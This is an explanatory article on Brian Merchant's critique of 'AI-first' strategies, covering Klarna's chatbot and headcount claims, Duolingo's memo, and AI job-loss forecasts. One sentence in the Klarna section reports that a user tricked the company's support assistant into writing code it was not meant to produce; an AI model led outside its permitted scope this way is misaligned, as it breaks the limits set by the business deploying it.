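# Brian Merchant on "AI-first" corporate strategies at Klarna, Duolingo and other companies

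## Merchant's early argument and Klarna's claims, 2023 to early 2025

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about automation and work. In 2025 he began writing about "AI-first" corporate strategies, meaning company policies of trying AI for a task before hiring or paying a person to do it. The dispute centred on Klarna, a Swedish payments firm that lets shoppers defer or split the cost of a purchase, and Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app. Both companies announced that software would do work they had been paying people for, and both later qualified what they had said. Merchant accused managers of choosing such cuts to lower labour costs and then presenting them as something technology had forced on them.

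Merchant was the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT set off the boom in generative AI (software that produces text, images and code). That September he published *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. His newsletter has the same name. *How AI adoption is sitting with workers*, from the AI Now Institute, describes him as journalist-in-residence at the institute, which researches AI policy. In the book he argues, as he told Hendrix (2023) in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, that the Luddites were fighting the factory system and not necessarily the machines. The people with the most capital could impose that system without the consent of those whose livelihoods it changed. On this view, a machine's owner decides who loses work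 and on what terms the rest carry on. The podcast episode by Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, applies the same idea to the present, with bosses using AI as leverage over workers.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Merchant set out the commercial half of the argument in *Afraid of AI?*, a Los Angeles Times column published on 31 March 2023. That week Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers had called for a pause in development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology. Merchant's explanation for why an executive would keep telling the public that his own product worries him was that the warnings are good marketing. He argued that people who buy automation are buying power, and a fearsome reputation does not put them off.

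Merchant connected this to job-loss forecasts by asking who would pay for AI. A frightening chatbot attracts curious individuals, but their monthly subscriptions seemed to him an unproven business. The larger sums would come from contracts with companies, which were promised cheaper labour through the fast production of advertising copy, slide decks, marketing emails and data entry. Merchant drew on the historian David Noble, whose studies of industrial automation in the 1970s and 1980s found that managers bought machines largely because they feared their competitors would, regardless of how useful the machines turned out to be. A forecast of mass job losses gives such managers a reason to buy, because it indicates how much they could save and suggests that rivals are about to do the same.

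OpenAI and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania had just published a similar forecast in a working paper, estimating that about 19% of jobs had at least half of their tasks "exposed" to language models. The press covered the paper as a warning, although exposure did not mean that workers would be dismissed. Dan Greene, an information-studies scholar whom Merchant quoted, thought the paper was closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy than to a scientific assessment. Merchant himself expected a less dramatic outcome than the forecasts did, in which many copywriters, coders and artists would find their work "not necessarily replaced but devalued" by cheap AI services.

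Merchant told Hendrix in April 2023 that he did not know how deliberate all this was. He suspected a feedback loop in which each alarming statement earned more coverage. Hendrix objected that OpenAI had been more open about the possible harms of its products than social media companies ever were, and that the public should want this from a technology firm. Merchant granted much of this, but asked why the direst warnings had arrived just as the company closed off its models and stood to make the most money. In a longer study, *AI Generated Business*, Merchant (2024) set aside the question of sincerity. He wrote that many at OpenAI clearly do believe in the risks, but that the risks serve as marketing regardless.

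This argument concerns sellers' motives and leaves open whether their forecasts are right, since a seller can profit from a prediction that comes true. Klarna was a customer, but from early 2024 its co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was making bolder statements about AI and jobs than some of the people who profit most directly from selling AI hardware.

### Klarna's claims in order

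Klarna began cutting staff months before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. That May, the company laid off about 700 people, nearly 10% of its 7,000 employees, according to Silicon Canals' *Klarna unveils AI assistant*. The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) reported that Klarna had blamed inflation and economic uncertainty at the time.

The hiring freeze followed in late 2023. Siemiatkowski said it began in October, and the press reported it in December. It covered everyone except engineers, and this time Klarna cited AI. The company said tools like ChatGPT let people work faster, so it would stop recruiting and see what happened. Headcount at the end of 2023 was about 25% below the average for the year, but a spokesperson told Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, that AI did not directly explain the fall.

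On 27 February 2024, Klarna issued the press release that made it famous as an AI company. Klarna (2024) reported that a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. It said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

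Readers soon noticed that 700 was also roughly the number of people Klarna had laid off in 2022. Fast Company pointed out the coincidence, and some outlets turned it into a story of replacement. IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago* claims in its headline that AI now does all of their work. That is wrong, because the layoffs came six months before ChatGPT existed and nearly two years before Klarna's assistant. Klarna has reason to deny a link, but the dates support its denial. In an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski put the 2022 cuts at around 800 people, said that none of them had been customer service agents, and called the two events "totally separate". Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People* also quotes Klarna as saying that the chatbot was "in no way connected" to the layoffs.

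In August 2024 Siemiatkowski told the Financial Times that Klarna spoke internally, and "directionally", of having about 2,000 employees, with no deadline. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, reported that headcount had already dropped from a peak of 5,000 to 3,800 (counts of Klarna's staff vary from report to report). Hogg also reported that the company planned no layoffs to reach 2,000 and would instead rely on natural attrition, not replacing people who leave.

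Klarna's shrinking headcount reveals little about AI, because attrition alone could have produced a similar drop. Siemiatkowski said about 20% of staff left each year. At that rate, a company of 4,500 that stops hiring will have about 3,600 people a year later, whether or not AI has taken over any work. Klarna's reported count in December 2024 was 3,500, and at the same rate it would fall below 2,000 between two and three years after that. AI might still help explain whether the company could run well with fewer people. As evidence that it could, Klarna cited revenue per employee, which had risen over a year from about $393,000 to $689,000. Hogg thought AI's part in the improvement might be overstated, since falling interest rates were helping Klarna and many technology firms were seeing the same gains from cutting staff they had over-hired during the pandemic.

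Siemiatkowski made his most sweeping statement in an interview with Bloomberg. Burleigh (2025), in *Klarna's CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job*, reports him as saying that AI could already do every job people do, and that the remaining question was how to apply it. Burleigh contrasted this with the view of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, that AI will mostly make workers more efficient. Siemiatkowski also said that the total salary bill would shrink and that the employees who stayed would see part of the saving in their pay. Merchant later complained that executives hide decisions about labour costs behind a story about technology, but Siemiatkowski described Klarna's decision openly: "By not hiring we're simply shrinking".

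The hiring freeze was also incomplete. Two days after Klarna reportedly said it had stopped hiring, the news site TechCrunch found more than 50 openings on the company's jobs page, according to EnterpriseAM's *Fintech CEO breaks Silicon Valley's silence on AI in the workforce*.

### What "700 agents" measures

The figure of 700 is Klarna's estimate of how many full-time customer service workers it would need to do the software's work. It does not count dismissals, and the workers in question were not on Klarna's payroll. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna buys customer service from outside suppliers. It had needed about 3,000 of their agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000".

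What happened to the others is unknown. Klarna told Gizmodo that its four or five suppliers had more than 650,000 employees in total and would move agents to other clients. Siemiatkowski put the suppliers' workforce at 200,000 in a post on X. A workforce of either size could absorb 700 people unless the other clients are buying the same kind of software, and Siemiatkowski acknowledged that risk when he warned about the longer term. Because Klarna outsources this work, it could cut its use of human agents by almost a quarter without announcing any layoffs.

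Klarna did not explain how it arrived at 700, but its other numbers allow a rough check. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had required 11 minutes of one agent's undivided attention, the total would be about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people at 160 hours each. The figure of 700 implies about three minutes of paid labour per chat. That is possible, because an agent can handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes describe the customer's wait for a solution. Still, an outsider could defend quite different totals from the same data.

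The assistant took on two thirds of the chats, but 700 agents are only 23% of 3,000. Work that never passed through chat may explain some of the gap, but most likely the assistant was getting the quick and easy questions.

A hands-on test from the same week supports that reading. *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), from The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, describes buying something through Klarna and then questioning the assistant about it. The assistant answered within 20 seconds, mostly by repeating or summarising Klarna's help pages with details of the order added, and passed anything more complex to a human. Fifteen minutes of probing failed to make it invent a false answer, though another user tricked it into writing computer code, which it was not supposed to do. It also switched to Hungarian, the tester's native language, with grammar as good as a person's. The tester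 concluded that Klarna had built a good replacement for first-level support, the staff who field routine questions, but nothing revolutionary. Around 2008 Citibank had automated 95% of its telephone support requests over two years and closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico, without a language model. One short trial cannot confirm Klarna's figures for satisfaction or repeat inquiries, but it does show that the 700 stood for first-level support work.

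The same article estimated that the assistant might eliminate 2,100 jobs, reasoning that 700 agents at any given moment means three shifts of 700. Siemiatkowski's account to CBS contradicts this, since a fall from 3,000 to a little over 2,000 is a loss of fewer than 1,000 jobs.

Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. The figure was therefore a forecast, made after one month of operation and measured against Klarna's own budget. He did not mention deducting the cost of building and running the assistant.

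### The claims and the share sale

Klarna was preparing an initial public offering (IPO) for most of this period. Investors had valued the company at $45.6 billion in 2021 but at only $6.7 billion a year later. By the end of February 2024, when Klarna published the assistant's first results, Bloomberg had reported that the company was talking to banks about a listing at $20 billion, as early as the third quarter of that year. Siemiatkowski said the same month that an IPO was probably a few years off. In November 2024 Klarna confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). By then analysts valued the company at about $14.6 billion. Klarna filed publicly in March 2025, and at the end of that month Newsio's *After 20 years at the helm Klarna's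 CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski* (2025) gave a possible valuation of $15 billion. Klarna completed the IPO that September. By then it was "back to hiring people", according to Business Day's *Klarna CEO admits lender went too fast on AI* (2025).

Journalists connected Klarna's AI claims with its efforts to attract investors early on. In February 2024 Hogg remarked that there might be no better time for Klarna to use AI to become nimbler, because investors were bidding up AI-linked stocks. That August he wrote that Siemiatkowski would be making every public comment with the IPO in mind. The only person with inside experience to say something similar was a former Klarna manager, whom Noam Scheiber quoted in the New York Times. According to EnterpriseAM's summary of the report, the manager saw the AI statements as part of a plan to attract investors when the company worried that it had lost its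 appeal to them and to the press. The manager had left in 2022, before the freeze and the assistant, and so could describe Klarna's worries about its image but had not seen anyone plan the AI announcements.

Siemiatkowski gave another reason for publishing the figures, which was to warn policymakers that the change had already begun. He may well have meant it. His launch statement asked politicians to consider the effects on society and also promised "better returns for our investors".

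OpenAI also used the numbers, publishing them on its website in a customer story titled *Klarna*, which ends by inviting readers to learn about ChatGPT for business. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm and investor in OpenAI, wrote in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that since the announcement every company it spoke to had wanted to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing". This closely resembles the fear of missing out that Merchant had described a year earlier, though the alarming claim now came from a customer.

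Merchant does not seem to have made the point himself at the time. His only known mention of Klarna before April 2025 is a passing one in *AI Generated Business*, which names it with the consultancy PwC and the biotech firm Moderna as a leading user of OpenAI's products but does not discuss its staff.

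## Duolingo's "AI-first" memo and Merchant's response, spring 2025

Klarna announced its AI policy mostly in interviews and press releases, while Duolingo set out its policy as rules for its own teams. On Monday 28 April 2025, Duolingo posted on LinkedIn an email to all staff in which Luis von Ahn, its co-founder and chief executive, said the company was "going to be AI-first". Merchant's first post about the announcement dates it to "Monday, April 29th", but 29 April was a Tuesday, and Willison (2025), a programmer who collects quotations on his blog, lists the memo under 28 April.

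### What von Ahn ordered

Von Ahn listed five "constructive constraints". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI can handle. It would look for AI use when hiring and weigh it in performance reviews. A team could add staff only if it could not automate more of its work, and most departments would start projects to change how they operate. Earlier in the memo, he wrote that Duolingo should not wait for the technology to be perfect, and that he would rather "take occasional small hits on quality than move slowly and miss the moment".

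The hiring rule was looser than Klarna's freeze, since a team could still grow, but only if it proved that it had nothing left to automate. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, had recently published a similar rule, requiring teams that wanted more people to show why AI could not do the job. Von Ahn did not give a deadline for phasing out contractors, say how many people would be affected, or explain who would judge whether AI could "handle" a task.

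He did promise that "this isn't about replacing Duos with AI". Duos are Duolingo's employees, not its contractors, so he could make that promise and still phase the contractors out.

Von Ahn's main reason was that Duolingo needs a great deal of teaching material, and he wrote that producing enough of it without AI would take decades. He also compared the change with the company's 2012 decision to build for mobile phones first. He presented the technology as unstoppable ("It's not a question of if or when") but Duolingo's response as a "call" that the company was making. The memo only partly fits Merchant's charge that executives hide their decisions behind the technology, because von Ahn called the policy a choice and gave a reason for it.

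### The contractors who had already gone

Merchant replied that week with a newsletter post titled "The AI jobs crisis is here, now". A former Duolingo contractor had told him the policy was not new. By this account, the company cut about 10% of its contractors at the end of 2023 and cut more in October 2024. It replaced translators with AI in 2023 and writers in 2024.

Duolingo had confirmed part of this long before the memo. *Duolingo Sounds AI Layoffs Alarm as Human Translators Replaced*, from Tech.co, quotes a spokesperson who said the company no longer needed as many people for some of the contractors' work and that "part of that could be attributed to AI". The company maintained that it had laid off no translators. It had let their contracts expire at the end of 2023. The public learned of the cuts from a former contractor's Reddit post, which described a team of four translators in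 which two lost their work and two stayed on to check the AI's output.

The evidence for the October 2024 round is thinner because it rests on one former contractor's word, but von Ahn's memo makes it more believable. He counted "replacing a slow, manual content creation process with one powered by AI" among Duolingo's best recent decisions, which means the company had already automated much of the work that writers and translators used to do. The memo's first rule extended a practice at least 16 months old.

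Von Ahn later insisted that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees and that its use of contractors had always gone up and down, according to Fortune (2025). The contractor's account is compatible with both statements. Letting a contract lapse isn't usually considered a layoff, though the translator still loses the income. Fortune also cited a 2025 MIT report that found AI was mainly displacing outsourced and offshore work and leaving domestic full-time jobs alone. If that is right, a count of announced layoffs will miss most of the early losses.

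### Merchant's evidence for a crisis

Merchant defined the AI jobs crisis as "a series of management decisions" by executives who wanted to lower labour costs and tighten their control. He conceded that generative AI was far from a general replacement for workers. To him, the crisis consisted of lost commissions, falling pay and jobs that companies never advertised, and he looked for it among freelancers, recent graduates and US government employees.

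For freelancers, Merchant pointed to the declining income of artists, writers and illustrators. Official statistics record such losses poorly. When an illustrator's clients stop calling, there is no employer to report a dismissal, and the illustrator may still count as self-employed while earning half as much. The lack of data also makes it hard to tell how much of the decline is due to AI, because clients also cut commissions when their budgets shrink. Merchant has relied mainly on testimony, which he later gathered in a series called "AI Killed My Job". The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that interviewed him in 2026, says he has spoken to hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted. Those interviews can establish how managers use the software, but not how common the losses are, because the workers were answering a call for stories about lost work.

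Merchant cited an Atlantic article by Derek Thompson, who had noticed that unemployment among recent American graduates was unusually high. Thompson offered AI as one possible cause, alongside a job market that had never fully recovered from the pandemic and a college degree that was losing its value to employers. AI could be reducing entry-level hiring because companies were giving junior employees' tasks to software, or because they were spending so much on AI that they had less left for new staff. The spending explanation suits Merchant's argument better, because it holds even if the software turns out to be useless. In May 2025 the link between AI and entry-level hiring was a hypothesis. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that researchers at Stanford and the payroll company ADP had since found stronger signs that AI is reducing entry-level work.

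Merchant's most polemical comparison was with the US government. The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Trump in early 2025. Merchant wrote that the jobs crisis was DOGE dismissing tens of thousands of civil servants while "waving the banner of 'an AI-first strategy'", not a robot uprising. The dismissals illustrate well what he means by a management decision, since nobody had shown that software could do those employees' work. But they are weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because the administration wanted a smaller civil service and would probably have cut it without any new technology.

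### Amodei's forecast and the permission structure

Merchant made a fuller case on 31 May 2025 in "The 'AI jobs apocalypse' is for the bosses", a response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Three days earlier, the news site Axios had published an interview in which Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Amodei urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the danger. He said AI developers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also floated a tax on AI companies' revenue, which may suggest that he was not only trying to sell more software.

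The forecast has changed several times since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, recounts that Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026 and called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get far more done. By June he was warning again that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory also expected no noticeable rise from AI over the next year. This counts against the early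 end of Amodei's range, but the range runs to 2030, so Lichtenberg's headline is premature in treating it as a refutation.

Merchant's objection to Amodei's forecast did not depend on its numbers. The forecast describes AI eliminating jobs and leaves out the managers who decide to eliminate them. Merchant argued that this kind of story gives executives a "permission structure" for cuts they might otherwise have to defend. An executive who wants a lower wage bill would normally have to explain why particular employees should go now. If everyone already believes that AI is about to take those jobs, the executive can present the cuts as foresight. Employees may then blame the technology, and the executive never has to show that the software can do their work. Merchant insisted that executives were still choosing to make the cuts and should answer for that choice.

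His example was the news site Business Insider. On 29 May, the day after the Axios interview appeared, its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told staff in a memo that the company would lay off about 21% of them and was going all in on AI. She wrote that more than 70% of employees already used a business version of ChatGPT regularly and that her goal was 100%.

The example only partly supports Merchant's argument. Peng named AI as part of the company's future in the memo that announced the cuts, and Merchant objected to that pairing. But her main explanation was that Business Insider had to survive sudden falls in traffic that it could not control. The Wall Street Journal soon reported, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, that visits to the site from search engines had dropped by 55% in three years. The company had also made smaller rounds of layoffs in 2023 and 2024, and it was probably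 going to shrink whatever Peng said about AI. The timing also rules out a direct link to Amodei's interview, since no company plans a layoff of that size overnight. Merchant could still be right if the permission came from years of such forecasts rather than one interview, but that is harder to test.

### Managers, vendors and investors

Merchant thinks these announcements primarily serve managers. He says so in the title of the May post, and in his definition of the crisis he names what they gain, lower labour costs and more control. He returned to the point in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026), about a study of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Reviewers in leadership roles were the most positive about AI, while 53% of all the 2026 reviews that mentioned it were negative. Only 20% of the complaints concerned replacement by AI, while others were about having AI tools forced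 on staff (14%) or companies neglecting their core business for AI (13%). Merchant concluded that people's feelings about AI at work depend on how much power they have there. People who post reviews are not a random sample of workers, but one would expect this pattern if managers choose the tools and their staff have to use them.

AI companies benefit too, as Merchant had already argued in 2023. In the same article, he extended this to those companies' investors, writing that predictions of a jobs apocalypse go "awfully well" with selling managers labour-saving tools, and that this "has undoubtedly underwritten much of the investment in the AI boom". He does not say there that von Ahn wrote his memo to please Duolingo's shareholders.

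Anthropic's later pitch to investors partly supports the link. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, quotes the registration statement for the company's share sale, in which Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025. Scherer takes this to mean that Anthropic hopes to perform nearly all of that work. Anthropic's own wording is milder and describes its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive, which would increase the value of what they do. Still, Anthropic measured its potential market by the work that people now do.

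Other writers have made the stronger claim that employers boast about job cuts to impress their shareholders. In a June 2025 Wall Street Journal article quoted by the finance blog Naked Capitalism (2025), Chip Cutter wrote that bosses were "showing off to Wall Street" that they had embraced AI and were serious about becoming lean. Cutter was describing large companies that advertised their shrinking workforces, but Duolingo was not shrinking its permanent staff.

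The case for reading von Ahn's memo this way is circumstantial. Duolingo published it where investors could see it, three days before reporting its quarterly results. But a listed company reports every quarter, so many of its announcements will fall close to results. Duolingo also did not need to distract anyone from poor performance. Merritt reported that week that its paid subscribers had grown from just under 2 million in 2021 to more than 8 million in 2024. Most of the memo consists of instructions that only employees could carry out. Von Ahn may have hoped that shareholders would like it, but nobody from inside the company seems to have said so. At Klarna, a former manager did connect the company's AI statements with a wish to attract investors.

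### Can managers choose?

Critics of AI layoffs often treat two claims as one, that AI cannot do the work and that managers are free to decide whether it should. Scherer makes the first claim. He sees no evidence that generative AI can replace knowledge workers on a large scale, or that it is already doing so. Merchant sometimes comes close to saying the same. In an interview that the AI Now Institute excerpted on its website, he described a "wide gulf" between technology executives' predictions and what was happening in workplaces, and in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) he wrote that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them.

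His main argument does not depend on limits to what AI can do, which the next model may remove. Suppose software can translate a Duolingo exercise as well as a contractor can. Someone at Duolingo would still have to choose whether to keep the contractor and publish twice as many exercises, or end the contract and keep the money.

Managers can also replace people with software that does the work badly. Von Ahn accepted some loss of quality in advance, so his policy did not require AI to match the contractors at everything. A company can also cut staff before software can do a whole job. McCrory pointed out that there is no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task. But if software took over 40% of a ten-person team's hours, a manager could try to run the team with six people. McCrory's observation is a good reason to doubt that AI will abolish whole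 occupations soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will lead to job cuts.

A defender of the executives can accept all this and reply that competition leaves them little choice. If rivals use AI to produce courses at a fraction of the cost, a company that keeps paying people to write them may lose its customers and then its staff. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner that shows how this can happen. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed a highly productive mechanical tomato harvester. Only growers with plenty of capital could afford it, and the rest could not compete. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 by 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. A grower who refused to buy the machine out of loyalty to the pickers would probably have lost the farm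 without saving their jobs.

This is a serious problem for Merchant, because a company that must either cut staff or go out of business has little choice. How serious it is depends on the company. The harvester had a proven cost advantage, whereas the managers in David Noble's studies, which Merchant had used in 2023, bought machines largely because they feared that their competitors would. Duolingo was growing quickly in the spring of 2025 and was not fighting for survival. Von Ahn's worry about missing "the moment" concerned future rivals, and he may have been right about them, but the company could still choose how fast to move and what to offer the contractors it no longer wanted. Business Insider had less choice, because its traffic had already fallen. The defence fails altogether for DOGE, because federal agencies were not at risk of losing customers to a rival government.

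Competition also limits a single company more than it limits a legislature or a union. When a rule binds every employer in an industry, a more generous firm need not fear losing to a harsher one. Merchant himself looks to this kind of remedy. In September 2026 he praised a campaign by California's unions for bills to protect workers from surveillance and exploitation.

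## What Klarna and Duolingo did next, May 2025 to late 2026

By the end of May 2025, the chief executives of both companies had softened what they had said about AI. In another interview with Bloomberg on 8 May, ten days after von Ahn's memo, Siemiatkowski said that cost had weighed too heavily in how Klarna organised its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna was now recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Finextra reported that the company was "evolving" its strategy, while Mousico's headline was *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*.

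### Klarna's new human agents

Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the recruitment drive began with two freelance agents. They were in a pilot that let workers choose their own schedules and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Siemiatkowski called it an "Uber type of setup" and thought keen Klarna customers might want to sign up.

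According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he hoped these agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" that Klarna was using through outside suppliers. He did not intend the new agents to take work back from the chatbot. A successful pilot would therefore have moved work from one group of people outside Klarna's payroll to another.

Klarna denied that it was retreating from automation. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from hiring the freelance agents, the company was still not replacing people who left, and that "we're very much still AI-first". A week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the headlines had been wrong. The assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats, the same share as in its first month, and Klarna now estimated that it did the work of 800 full-time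 agents, up from 700. It could now also explain why Klarna had refused someone a service. The new human agents would handle complicated conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced. Siemiatkowski admitted that he tended to promise in three months what would probably take three years.

Some of the figures he gave are hard to reconcile with the old ones. He said the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, but Klarna had counted 2.3 million conversations in the first month alone. If the errands would take 800 people working 160 hours a month, each one takes about six minutes of labour, compared with about three minutes per conversation in the 2024 figures. The assistant may have been getting harder questions, as Siemiatkowski claimed, or an errand may be a bigger unit than a conversation. Klarna also repeated its 2024 figures for repeat inquiries and resolution time, unchanged.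 An assistant handling harder questions would be unlikely to score exactly the same, so Klarna may have been quoting the old results.

Klarna's statements about quality also seem to conflict. It told Kantrowitz that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, a week after its chief executive had said quality was too low. The most likely explanation is that average satisfaction doesn't reflect the difficult cases. If most customers only want to know whether a payment went through, quick, correct answers will keep the average up, however badly the service treats the few with complicated disputes. Fore reported in *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce* that some customers had complained about the lack of human support.

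A month after promising that customers could always reach a person, Siemiatkowski predicted that human customer service would become "a VIP thing" that customers might pay more for (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025, *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*).

Klarna kept raising its estimate of how much work the assistant did. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Even if all the savings came in a single year, they would be less than 3% of Klarna's operating expenses.

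The pilot had not replaced the suppliers by the end of that year. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers its banking subsidiary, still described outsourcing customer service as a strategic choice. It also classed all employees as permanent and none as having non-guaranteed hours, so any on-demand agents were not included in the official headcount.

### How Klarna's workforce halved

In October 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had shrunk from 7,400 employees to about 3,000. HRreview's headline, *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*, attributes the reduction to AI, as does Fore's. Four months later he predicted on a podcast that the number of employees would fall below 2,000 by 2030 (Munis 2026, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). The table lists these figures with the more exact counts from Klarna's annual report and from the *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)*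 page on Stock Analysis, a financial data site.

| Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, around 2022 | 7,400 | Siemiatkowski, in Fore |
| December 2022 | 5,527 | Kantrowitz |
| December 2024 | 3,422 | Klarna |
| March 2025 | 3,225 | Stock Analysis |
| June 2025 | 3,098 | Stock Analysis |
| September 2025 | 2,907 | Stock Analysis |
| October 2025 | about 3,000 | Siemiatkowski, in Fore |
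| December 2025 | 2,795 | Klarna |
| 2030 (forecast) | fewer than 2,000 | Siemiatkowski, in Munis |

AI cannot explain the first part of the decline. By December 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old, Klarna had already lost nearly 1,900 people from its peak, more than two fifths of the fall to 3,000. Stock Analysis gives a higher headcount of 6,011 for the end of 2022, which would make the early loss about a third of the fall. The peak figure may also include consultants, whom Klarna now counts separately (354 at the end of 2025). On any of these counts, measuring AI's effect from 7,400 includes departures that came before it. Klarna's case is stronger if the comparison starts in December 2022, because its staff still fell by 49% over the next three years.

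The May 2022 layoff accounts for about 700 of the early departures. Since then Klarna has relied mainly on attrition. "So we're simply not recruiting, which means that we can avoid doing layoffs", Siemiatkowski said in the interview quoted by HRreview. The annual report broadly supports him, although it does not separate resignations from dismissals. In 2025, 740 employees left, a turnover rate of 22%. This is about 14 a week, in line with the 10 to 15 he had mentioned to Edgecliffe-Johnson that June. Headcount fell by less than 740, so Klarna must have added between 110 and 170 people, depending on which of the report's two figures for the start of the year one uses, or roughly one for every five who left.

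Klarna's headcount fell through attrition, but that does not explain why the company could manage without replacing most of the people who left. Its best-documented use of AI, the customer service assistant, explains little of this, because the agents whose work it took over were employed by suppliers and were not on Klarna's payroll.

The evidence that AI replaced employees comes from Siemiatkowski's description of how Klarna reorganises work. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that the company gathers about 200 employees at a time on video calls and asks them where technology could remove inefficiencies. This can leave dozens of people without a role. Klarna puts them "on the bench" until someone resigns and a job opens up, and he said that 80% find a new position within days. Software thus removes some jobs, and the people who did them fill vacancies left by attrition. It is unclear what happens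 to the other 20%.

Siemiatkowski also gave a reason unrelated to AI. Klarna had cut staff to reduce its losses, and he told Edgecliffe-Johnson that his own over-hiring had partly caused those losses. A company with too many employees can let some go without needing other people or AI to do their work.

Klarna coped well financially with fewer employees. Klarna (2026) reported in February that revenue had grown 104% since the end of 2022 while operating expenses had fallen 8%. It put revenue per employee at $1.24 million and credited "AI-enabled productivity". But nobody outside Klarna can tell from these totals how much AI contributed and how much came from cutting surplus staff. Revenue per employee also leaves out the suppliers' agents, who help earn the revenue but do not count as employees.

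The forecast for 2030 implies a slower decline than a hiring freeze would cause. If a fifth of employees leave each year and Klarna hires nobody, its workforce will fall from 2,795 to fewer than 2,000 during 2027. To still have about 2,000 employees in 2030, Klarna would have to replace more than half of the people who leave, a far higher share than in 2025. Siemiatkowski told the podcast that he did not foresee any layoffs. He expected to keep the staff who deal with large retailers such as Nike, because he thought those relationships needed a human.

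The annual report also shows that the number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39% in 2025, from 775 to 474, while the total fell by 18%. A hiring freeze would cause this even without AI, since employees turn 31 and few younger people join. It is still a loss for recent graduates, and an example of what Merchant describes as jobs disappearing because companies never advertise them.

Siemiatkowski said that employee compensation at Klarna had risen by nearly 50%, according to Munis, and HRreview reported that the company expected its total wage costs to stay flat. This complicates Merchant's claim that managers use AI to lower labour costs, because Klarna was spending some of what it saved on the remaining staff. But Klarna's revenue has doubled, so a flat wage bill is a much smaller share of it. The gains were also unequal, with Klarna's highest-paid person receiving 467 times the median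 employee's pay in 2025.

The word "reversal" therefore fits Klarna's statements better than its staffing. Siemiatkowski admitted a mistake about quality, and the company changed its policy on one kind of customer service work by starting a small pilot. But Klarna kept the assistant, and its workforce continued to shrink.

### The share sale and the 2026 results

Klarna's shares began trading in New York on 10 September 2025, priced at $40 each in an offering that valued the company at about $15 billion. Existing shareholders sold most of the shares, about 29 million in the main offering, for nearly $1.2 billion. Klarna sold 5 million and raised $169 million after costs. Because its early investors had much more money at stake in the sale than the company did, they had a motive to want a good story about AI, but that is not evidence that anyone made up the story for their benefit.

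AI may have helped to sell Klarna's shares, but by 8 April 2026 they had fallen to $13.36, a third of the offer price. Klarna's results depended much more on its lending than on its chatbot. Credit losses in the banking business rose by 2.5 billion kronor in 2025, more than four times what the chatbot had reportedly saved.

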